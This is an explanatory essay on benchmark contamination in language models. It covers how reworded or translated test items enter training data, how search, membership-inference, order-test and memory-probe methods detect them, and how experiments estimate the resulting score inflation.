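In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items. The model scored on par with GPT-4, which was then far ahead of any model of that size. N-gram searches did not reliably detect the reworded items.

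Translation has a similar effect. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) trained four open models on increasing amounts of test material in Arabic and then tested them on the English originals. All four improved on MMLU. An English n-gram search of the Arabic text would have found almost nothing, since the two versions share little beyond numbers and symbols.

Developers now reword and translate web text on a very large scale, so reworded test items could reach training data by accident, though neither experiment shows how often they do. NVIDIA used models to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), producing about 2.83 trillion tokens. Its widely used English web collection also includes text that models have reworded or turned into questions and answers. If a source page quotes a test item, the pipeline can unintentionally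 produce a paraphrase or translation of it.

It therefore helps to search the source documents before rewriting or translating them. *MultiSynt/MT* did this for one of its own training experiments, removing test material from the English text. But the corpus it released, which covers 36 languages, has not been cleaned this way. A developer that trains on it has to search translated text that no longer contains the English wording of the test items.

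Embedding search can find some of these items. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every test item.
2. Split the training data into passages and compute an embedding for each.
3. Compare each item with the passages, usually by cosine similarity: cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.
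4. Keep the nearest passages to each item, or all those above a chosen similarity.
5. Have a person or a language model compare each of these candidates with the item and decide whether it is the same question.

A multilingual embedding model could place the Spanish quiz about lumps of dough from the earlier example close to the original question about bowls of dough, even though the two share no n-grams.

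The paraphrase could also rank below a hundred ordinary pages about baking. Embeddings capture topic as well as meaning, so a different question on the same subject may be closer to an item than a free paraphrase is. If the developer keeps only the ten nearest passages in step 4, the paraphrase may not be among them, and then even a careful judge in step 5 won't see it. Keeping more passages means more reading. The problem is presumably worse for specialized biology tests, where many papers and protocols discuss the same few techniques.

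Developers often use n-grams and embeddings together. *Rufus-Air*'s developers removed 4,187 examples from its fine-tuning data this way, leaving about 9 million. They consider large-scale contamination very unlikely after these checks, but acknowledge that such filters cannot rule out all leakage. That seems about right, since the filters would probably detect a wholesale copy of a test but could easily miss a few dozen reworded items.

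### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English with about 30 billion parameters, and published much of its training data. Members of the public looked through one of the datasets and found reworded GPQA questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues confirmed the finding and explained how the questions had got there in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

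The dataset, QA-base, was supposed to contain practice questions. Many tests come with a training set, which developers may use freely, and a separate test set. The consortium reworded the questions in the training sets of 25 standard tests and included them in English and German. GPQA has no training set. Its creators published all the questions as a single file, which the hosting platform labels "train" by default. The consortium's program selected files by their labels, so it reworded the real test questions and machine-translated them into German.

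QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the annealing stage, a late part of training in which developers concentrate on their best material. During that stage the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the best-known subset, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. Droste and colleagues had been tracking its scores throughout and saw nothing odd, because the rise was gradual and other tests improved by similar amounts. A programming test went up by 18.3 points, and the science and technology part of MMLU by 9.0. How much of the 11-point gain on GPQA came from the exposed questions is unknown. (The consortium did not train a second model without them.)

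It then checked the rest of QA-base and found three more tests with the same labelling problem, none of which it had used to evaluate the model. It withdrew the GPQA results, published a corrected dataset, and now selects training sets from a checked list instead of by label. It also screens its final training data for n-gram overlap with all its tests. The checked list addresses the mistake of relying on labels. The n-gram screen probably would not have caught the problem, because the questions had been reworded and half the dataset's languages were different from the test's.

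According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), project participant Nicolas Flores-Herr thinks the incident shows that the open approach works, since outsiders found the problem only because the data were public. His argument is convincing in this case, because the consortium's own monitoring had missed the questions and the public found them within about two weeks of the release. But we can't infer from this how many other problems the public missed. Outsiders also can't search all the data, because the consortium licensed one collection of German newspaper and trade-press articles commercially and can't redistribute the text.

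### What a clean search proves

A negative search result applies only to the method used and the data searched. If a 20-gram search finds no matches, that is good evidence that the searched data contains no verbatim copies of the test items, but poor evidence that it contains no paraphrases.

The developer can work out how much a clean result is worth if it knows how often its search misses things. Suppose that, before the search, it thinks there is a 30% chance that a given item is in the training data in some form. If the search finds 60% of exposed items and raises no false alarms, then:

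chance of exposure after a clean search = (0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) ≈ 15%

If the search found 95% of exposed items, the chance would fall to about 2%. The developer can estimate the search's detection rate by planting reworded and translated items in a sample of its data and counting how many the search finds. The estimate will be too high if real paraphrases are looser than the planted ones.

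The search must also cover all the training data, because no matching method can find overlap in a source that isn't searched. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an ordinary n-gram search found that 175 of the 450 items in a logic test (38.9%) shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data. The original check had skipped the source of the overlap because everyone assumed it was for testing only, a mistake similar to the one behind Soofi S. The researchers also searched the English originals that accompanied their translated training questions and found no overlap with their English tests.

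The same search needs to cover fine-tuning data, text written by other models, and data from outside suppliers. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, this includes any data the developer used to fine-tune its test-only copy of the model, even if it never releases that copy. A developer that trains on outputs from another company's model can search those outputs, but usually has no access to that model's training data.

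Outsiders could search Soofi S's training data because the consortium had published it. For closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, only the developer can run the search. Outsiders can still look for signs that the finished model memorized test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this by checking whether models write out test items that are not in the prompt. A developer can also let others verify its search. Without such verification, the public evidence that Claude Opus 4.5's training data contained little of Humanity's Last Exam is Anthropic's statement that its staff searched for it.

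## Testing a finished model for memory of the items

Outsiders can rarely search the training data themselves. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, looked at the top ten models on a leaderboard and found that none of the developers had disclosed its training data. But outsiders can still test the finished model for signs that it remembers the items. The main tests need different kinds of access:

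| Test | What the evaluator gives the model | What the evaluator measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The text of one item | How probable the text is according to the model | The model's probability for each token of a supplied text |
| Order test | The whole test file, in its published order and in shuffled orders | Whether the published order is more probable than the shuffled ones | The same probabilities |
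| Memory probe | An item with a part missing | Whether the model supplies the missing part | Ordinary chat access |

The developer has all of this access. Outsiders can get token probabilities from any model they can download, but for a closed model they depend on what the company chooses to offer.

### Membership inference

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises the probabilities of text in the training data, so an evaluator can look for signs that an item was in that data by checking whether the model gives it suspiciously high probabilities. Researchers call this membership inference.

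The simplest version averages over all the tokens. But most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict whether or not the model has met the text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Min-K%, which uses only the least likely k% of tokens. They reasoned that a new text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score of a text x is:

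Min-K%(x) = (1 ÷ E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. A score closer to zero is a sign of exposure. Shi and colleagues tried several values of k and settled on 20.

The dough question used earlier includes the ten words "bowls of the same yeast dough stand for an hour". If each word is one token, a k of 20 means that only two of them count, probably "bowls" and "yeast". A model that did not train on the question might give them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005, for a score of (ln 0.02 + ln 0.005) ÷ 2, or about −4.6. A model that trained on it might give them 0.20 and 0.10, for a score of about −2.0. With a cut-off of −3, the evaluator would flag only the second model.

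To choose a cut-off, the evaluator needs some texts that are known to be in the training data and some that cannot be. Without both, the evaluator can't tell how often the method raises false alarms. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to flag texts made up of common words even when they were not in the training data. A refined version called Min-K%++ adjusts for this, but it needs the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, which closed models such as GPT-3 don't provide.

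Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen text from the training data as more likely to have been trained on than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Shi and colleagues built a test set called WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events, counting articles from before 2017 as seen and those about events from 2023 onwards as unseen. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on this set. They also planted 200 items from each of four public tests in 27 million tokens of ordinary text and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture once. In this experiment, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.86. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each piece of text changes the model. With a learning rate ten times lower,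 the AUC for one test of yes-or-no questions fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

### Near-chance results on pre-training data

Later experiments on pre-training data gave much weaker results. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods, including Min-K%, on the Pythia models. These are open models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset with a separate test portion. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code, where it reached about 0.72.

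Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for why it is hard to detect whether a model trained on a passage. First, developers train on an enormous amount of text and go through most of it about once, so a single passage has little effect on the model. Detection improved for models that had gone through their data several times. Second, unseen text overlaps with training text. On average, 41% of the seven-word runs in the unseen biomedical papers also appeared somewhere in the training data. This overlap makes a biology test harder to check, since its questions probably share stock phrases with thousands of papers that the model did train on. The detection methods also tend to classify a training passage as unseen after small changes to its wording.

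Much of the earlier success on WikiMIA probably came from differences in the articles' dates. If all the unseen articles are about events from 2023 onwards, a detector can separate them from the older ones by topic and vocabulary. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Das and colleagues in which a simple word-counting program, without access to a language model, identified 94.7% of the seen articles with a false-alarm rate of 5%. No membership inference method had done nearly as well on the same articles.

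Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using the Pythia models. The developers had published the order of the training data and copies of the models saved partway through training, so Wang and colleagues could treat the text used before a copy was saved as seen and the text used afterward as unseen. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets should differ only in whether the model had trained on them. Programs given only the text could not tell the sets apart. Neither could any of six membership inference methods, whose AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

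These models are tiny by current standards. Larger models memorize more, and Duan and colleagues found that detection improved slightly with size, so the methods may work somewhat better on a frontier model. But outsiders can't check this without knowing what was in the model's training data.

Researchers continue to develop new detectors, often testing them on the same flawed test set, WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses it as one of its two benchmarks. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% had average AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62 on five open models, depending on text length, and 0.53 to 0.58 when the text was paraphrased.

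Fine-tuning data can be easier to detect than pre-training data. Fu and colleagues found AUCs close to 0.5 on pre-training data, but up to 0.994 on one dataset that developers had used to fine-tune a medical model. On another dataset from the same fine-tuning, however, no method exceeded 0.60. They also reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and found that the methods rest on eight assumptions, such as that a model can recite its training data, and that six of the eight can fail.

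An evaluator with a large budget can do better by training many reference models and comparing the suspect model with them. Hayes and Shumailov (2025) did this for models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The method did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. For a frontier model, presumably only the developer could afford to train the reference models.

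Most of these figures also come from models that have only been pre-trained. Frontier developers then train their models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This can change the probabilities the model assigns to text, so a cut-off chosen on a base model may not suit the released one.

A signal that is useless for judging one item can still provide evidence about a whole test. Suppose an evaluator has 500 suspect items and 500 comparable items that the model cannot have seen, and the signal separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.55. If the model had no memory of the suspect items, the AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.018, so 0.55 would be 2.7 standard errors too high. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. This works only if the two sets are alike in every other respect, and most public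 tests have no comparable set of unseen items.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for memory of the items without a second set of questions. It compares how probable the model finds the test in its published order and in a shuffled order. A model that trained on the test file may have learned the order of the questions, in which case the published order will be more probable.

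The evaluator joins all the items into one long text in the published order and gets the model's log-probability for it. The evaluator then shuffles the items m times, gets the log-probability of each shuffled version, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of shuffled versions that are more probable than the published order) ÷ (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, of which two are more probable than the published order, p is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03.

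If the model never trained on the test and the published order was arbitrary, the published order is just another random order. When the evaluator ranks all 100 versions by probability, it is therefore equally likely to take any place from first to hundredth. The p-value is this place divided by 100, so it is 0.05 or less only when the published order is among the top five. This happens 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The same reasoning applies to any other cut-off and any model, whereas Min-K% does not guarantee a false-alarm rate.

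With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, and much stronger evidence would take a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version of the test, in which they divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This can produce extremely small p-values with a modest number of shuffles, but the false-alarm rate is only approximately correct.

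To test this method, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens, including ten test files they had planted. The three tests planted once went undetected, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. All seven planted ten times or more had p-values below 0.0000000001. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. A public test copied to several websites could easily exceed that number unless the developer removes duplicates before training.

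They then checked four open models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, against eight public tests and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, which they describe as borderline because they ran so many comparisons that one or two low values could occur by chance.

The test detects only copies that keep the items together in their published order. If the training data contained the questions only one at a time on quiz pages, or only in translation, the p-value will usually be unremarkable because the model hasn't learned to assign a higher probability to the published order. The result also applies to the file as a whole, so the evaluator can't use it to decide which items to drop.

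The guarantee holds only if the published order was arbitrary. If a test runs from easy questions to hard ones, or groups questions about the same passage, a model could assign the published order a higher probability without having trained on it. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because their method flagged models that could not have trained on the test. They recommend that test makers shuffle their questions before publication and say that they did. This takes almost no effort, and the makers of a public biology or cyber test could do it too.

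### Asking for the missing part

Memory probes work with any chatbot. An evaluator can give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. If the model continues with 40 words of distinctive text exactly as published, its training data almost certainly included that text. Failure to continue is weak evidence that the text was absent. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced text word for word only after training on it repeatedly.

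For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can hide one of the wrong answers, tell the model which answer is right, and ask for the hidden one. Hiding the right answer would be a poor test of memory, because a knowledgeable model could work it out. In principle, nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong answer that a test author made up.

Reddy and Karmakar ran this probe on six models with 513 MMLU questions, along with a second probe in which they removed a word from the question. They flagged an item if the model supplied at least half the tokens of the hidden answer or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the items for each model. A web search for the same questions had flagged only 13.8%.

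The search probably missed many copies, since it covered only excerpts from the top five results. But 72.5% is almost certainly too high as an estimate of memory. Reddy and Karmakar compare their results with random guessing, but models guess far better than chance. Almost anyone could complete "four bowls of the same yeast ___ stand for an hour". If three of the answers are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth is obviously "false, false". When Reddy and Karmakar counted only exact copies of the hidden wrong answer, the average fell to 14.2%. They could have separated memory from good guessing by running the same probes on similar questions that the models could not have seen.

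One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, writes out long working before it answers. It supplied at least half of the hidden answer for 76.6% of the items, more than any other model, but never gave an exact answer or the exact missing word. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a diffuse form of memory. Given their own figures, a scoring problem seems at least as likely. The other models restored the missing word at least half the time, and in a related experiment DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of ordinary questions right, while the others got 53% to 83%. Evaluators who probe reasoning models should at least check by hand that their program is reading the final answer.

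In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model may refuse to complete a question about pathogens, and the refusal would look the same as having no memory of the question. To tell the two apart, the evaluator would need a test-only copy of the model with fewer safety restrictions, which outsiders rarely get.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more elaborate probe. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a report of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The projects are public, so the original human fixes are too. OpenAI tracks progress in this kind of work under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its danger thresholds.

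OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the model had to add a parameter to Django, a web framework. The hidden tests required the exact name edit_only, which the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter with this name around version 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned about the change from Django's release notes or something similar.

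The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's identification number, description, original fix and hidden tests. It had up to 15 turns per task and could adapt its approach by changing the instructions or the question, or by writing the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For cases rated "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and staff read the examples that the company published.

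All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. The published examples are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django bug. However, the prompt had already told it that the program should not query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could guess most of the fix from that. The fix also covers a missing password, which is harder to guess.
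- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix had removed. Those lines had been in Astropy's public code, so it could have learned them without seeing the fix.
- Gemini 3 Flash got only the identification number of a task. It gave the details of the problem and the exact change, including the line numbers. This is very hard to explain unless it had met the fix.

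The later versions of these projects contain the fixes, so a developer that trains on their code is training on the benchmark's answers. Whether a model learned a fix from the benchmark or from the project's own pages therefore makes little difference here.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models had seen. It reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but not by how much, so nobody can use the audit to correct a score. It also gives no false-alarm rate. With three models, 500 tasks and up to 15 turns each, there could have been up to 22,500 replies, and a few lucky matches would not be surprising. The best available comparison is with SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of tasks. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word, so the procedure doesn't find strong memory in every set of tasks.

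The company also left out reasoning models, which developers usually enter in such tests, and acknowledges that the models it did probe may be considerably less capable. The strongest evidence about a reasoning model probably still comes from the 31 near-impossible tasks. These flawed tasks turned out to detect exposure well, because a model that had never seen the answer would have had little chance of guessing an arbitrary name.

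OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation because of broken tasks, not because models remembered them. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, mostly because of faulty tests or unclear instructions.

### Looking inside the model

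Some researchers look for memory in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell suspect items from comparison items by their activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations may reflect memory of the suspect items or ordinary differences in topic or style between the two sets.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to correct for those differences. In simulations without any contamination, the obvious correction raised false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the control set. A more careful version kept to its intended false-alarm rate in the simulations. On real models, the correction was itself an uncertain estimate, and accounting for that uncertainty raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method also detected no contamination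 in models that researchers had contaminated on purpose. Braun leaves open whether language models have an internal signal of familiarity.

Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, train several copies of a model on the same data in different orders, so only someone who can train the model could use their method. They expect the copies to agree on questions that are easy even without memorization, and to vary more on questions they have memorized. They then multiply the probability of the right answer by 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation across the copies. If a copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and σ is 0.2, the corrected probability is 0.54. In tests on models of about 3 billion parameters, this correction brought the answers closer to those of an uncontaminated model than rewording the questions did. For a frontier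 model, several full training runs would be extremely expensive.

### What it means when a detector clears an item

The earlier calculation for a clean search of the training data assumed no false alarms. Suppose again that 30% of the items are exposed, this time in a 200-item test, and that a detector flags 60% of the exposed items but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Such a detector would be far better than most of the methods above are on pre-training data.

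| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Not exposed | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

An item that the detector clears still has a 24 in 150 chance of being exposed, or 16%.

If the developer drops the 50 flagged items, it loses 14 unexposed ones and keeps 24 exposed ones. A detector barely better than guessing would hardly help. If it caught 13% of exposed items with the same false-alarm rate, a cleared item would have a 29% chance of being exposed, compared with 30% before the test.

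Estimating the overall share of exposed items is easier than identifying them. In this example, the detector flags 25% of the test items. If the evaluator knows that it flags 60% of exposed items and 10% of unexposed ones, they can estimate the exposed share by subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the two rates: (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 30%.

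The items a detector misses may be those the model remembers least, in which case they would inflate the score less than the items the detector catches. This isn't guaranteed, because Braun cites research showing that a model can memorize an item without using the memory to answer it. Conversely, reworded items can raise a score considerably even though the model may be unable to recite the original.

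All of these calculations require error rates for the particular model and kind of item. A developer can measure these rates by planting known items in the training data, as it can for a search, but it then has to train a model on that data. Outsiders testing a closed model usually have to use rates from experiments on much smaller open models, and they have no good way to tell how far off those rates are.

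## Measuring how much exposure raises a score

Even a perfect detector would tell a developer only which items the model had met in training. It would not tell the developer how many points those items had added to the score, because the model may have gained nothing from an item, or may have been able to solve it anyway. A simple formula separates the quantities:

observed score = (1 − c)p + cq

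Here c is the exposed share of the items, p is the model's success rate on unseen items, and q is its success rate on exposed ones. Suppose c is 0.4, p is 0.30 and q is 0.80. The observed score is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.50. Without exposure the model would have scored 30%, so the score inflation is 20 points. In general:

score inflation = c(q − p)

A developer that sees only the 50% cannot infer the 30%. A test with c = 0.2, p = 0.45 and q = 0.70 also produces a score of 50%, but with only 5 points of inflation. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs both c and q, and it rarely knows either. Finding c takes a thorough search of the training data or a detector with known error rates. Sun and colleagues designed their correction method for evaluators who do not know which part of a test was exposed, since that is the usual situation. Finding q requires knowing which items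 were exposed, so any mistake about c also affects q.

The formula also treats exposed and unseen items as equally hard. If blogs and forums mostly quote the easier items, the model might have solved half of the exposed ones without training on them. In the first example, the inflation would then be 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 12 points instead of 20. The correct baseline is the same model's success rate on the same items if it had never trained on them. Nobody can observe that for a finished model, but researchers can approximate it by training their own models with and without the items.

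### Planting items in the training data

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text with added questions from seven public tests, including MMLU. They inserted the questions at random points, some 4 times, some 12 times and others up to 144 times, and left 10,000 questions out of the data. The models had 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio.

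| Model size | Score on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four repetitions raised the smallest model's score by about 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16. A single exposure usually changed the score by one or two points, which was too small to measure reliably.

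More training data made the effect smaller. With 12 repetitions, the 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues traced this to forgetting. In another run, they inserted the questions early and then continued training on fresh text. After five Chinchilla amounts of fresh text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen.

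They found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took a partly trained copy and inserted four tests into its training data four times each, which raised scores by 17 points on average. They then continued for 13% of the remaining training, which removed 87% of the gain. An advantage of about 2 points remained on two of the four tests.

Developers now train most models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so test questions that appear early in training may have little effect on the final score. But the forgetting depended on fresh text. When the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Questions scattered evenly through training also had a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the beginning or end. Copies of a public test on many websites would probably be scattered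 this way too.

The effect of exposure also depends on when it happens. From the published training settings of Llama 3 405B, Bordt and colleagues estimate that the model had forgotten at least the first 10% of its data, but they could not test this directly. A model has little time to forget items it sees in the last stages of training, such as the reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S's annealing data. Elicitation can expose a test-only copy of the model to items even later, just before the test.

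Questions with short answers are also easier to memorize than problems that need a long solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 1 and 3,162 copies of MATH to the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. MATH is a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Those copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest model's, far more than an accidental leak would normally supply.

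The models had memorized the text and learned no mathematics from it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to 0.04% or less. But the models trained without the test also scored close to zero, so the models had no real mathematical ability to combine with what they memorized. A frontier model might recall the first step of a solution and work out the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their models are too small to show whether models combine recall with reasoning in this way.

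A single copy of the test in the training data did change the probabilities that models assigned to the reference solutions. The researchers measured how improbable the solutions were under each model, then extrapolated the best value that a model trained without the test could reach with unlimited computing power. Almost every model trained on one copy did better than that limit. The limit is uncertain because the extrapolation starts from very small models, and the researchers note that their finding may conflict with the weak membership inference results of Hayes and Shumailov. The finding still suggests that a probability-based detector could correctly identify an item as exposed even if the exposure had added nothing to the score.

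Further training weakened the memorization here as well. Models trained on up to 16 times as much fresh text had less of an advantage on the planted test, because the copies made up a smaller share of their training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models with fewer than 10 copies of the test in their data. It made models with more copies worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorized. If a model does worse on a test after fine-tuning, the drop might therefore come from losing memorized answers that had inflated its score.

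Making the answers more random also reduced the inflation. Evaluators can set a model's temperature, which controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies, compared with a factor of about 2 for models trained on 10 copies or fewer. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution, and a wrong token is more likely in a long solution. Raising the temperature is unlikely to help much with a multiple-choice test, where the answer may be a single letter.

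Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a widely used grading program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. Before they fixed the program, a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored only about 70%, so q would have looked much lower than it was.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured exposure during fine-tuning by using answers that a model could not work out. Each task was a SQL query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model saw a meaningless key and four candidate values, and a private list determined which value went with the key. A model that had not trained on the list could only guess, so p was 25% by design.

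For each kind of task, Singh fine-tuned two adapters (small sets of extra weights) for Mistral 7B and two for Gemma 4 31B. One adapter in each pair trained on the answers to half the tasks, with each training record repeated 32 times, and the other trained on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore had a score from an exposed model and one from an otherwise similar unexposed model, so differences in task difficulty could not explain a gap between the scores. Singh then repeated the comparison with the tasks paraphrased, and again with the data fields renamed.

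| Model and task type | Gain on original tasks | Gain on paraphrased tasks | Gain with renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |

These gains are evidence that exposure can raise a score, but they don't reliably indicate how much it does so in practice. The models were tested right after exposure, with no later training to cause forgetting. But Singh ran the adapters at scales of 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably weakened their effect. Singh states that the results do not estimate the average effect of contamination from the web.

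The gains survived paraphrasing in Singh's experiment but not in Schaeffer and colleagues', probably because the small models in the latter had memorized exact wording. Singh's models had instead learned which value went with which key, and these pairs stayed the same in every version. A biology question seems closer to Singh's case, because a model can learn which answer goes with a described experiment and recognize the experiment when it is reworded. The 13-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-4 after training on reworded items also suggests that larger models can use what they memorized in one wording to answer a question in another.

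### Comparing old items with new ones

For a model that already exists, evaluators have to compare scores on different items. A developer that has searched its training data for test items can compare the model's scores on items that matched with its scores on those that did not. Bordt and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 used this kind of comparison to estimate gains of up to 8 points on one test of everyday reasoning and 14 points on another. The GPT-4 report concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. Both results could be wrong if the search missed exposed items or if the matched items were easier than the rest.

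Evaluators can avoid the search by writing a new test that closely matches the old one. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier. They wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and tried to match the originals on measures such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. The 8 points correspond to c(q − p) in the formula because they are the difference between scores on the whole old test and the whole new one.

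A twin test measures score inflation accurately only if its items are as difficult as the original ones. School problems are fairly easy to match because many people can try both sets. For a virology test, the developer would need enough specialists to write the new items and enough other specialists to attempt both sets. Any remaining difference in difficulty would look like score inflation.

Developers have since made more use of new tests that are not matched to an older test. For example, the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Such tests can give scores less affected by contamination, but they do not measure how inflated the scores on older tests were.

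If a model does much better on problems published before its training data ended than on later ones, exposure is a possible reason, but the difficulty of the problems may also have changed. Competition problems are harder in some years than in others, and test makers often look for harder questions as models improve.

An older model can help separate the effect of exposure from a difference in difficulty. Suppose a new model solves 70% of earlier items and 58% of later ones, a gap of 12 points. An older model, whose training ended before either group appeared, solves 45% of the earlier items and 40% of the later ones. It cannot have trained on either group, so its 5-point gap comes from difficulty or chance. Subtracting that from 12 leaves 7 points as an estimate of how much exposure raised the new model's score on the earlier items. This works only if the later items are harder by about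 the same amount for both models, which is less likely the further apart their abilities are.

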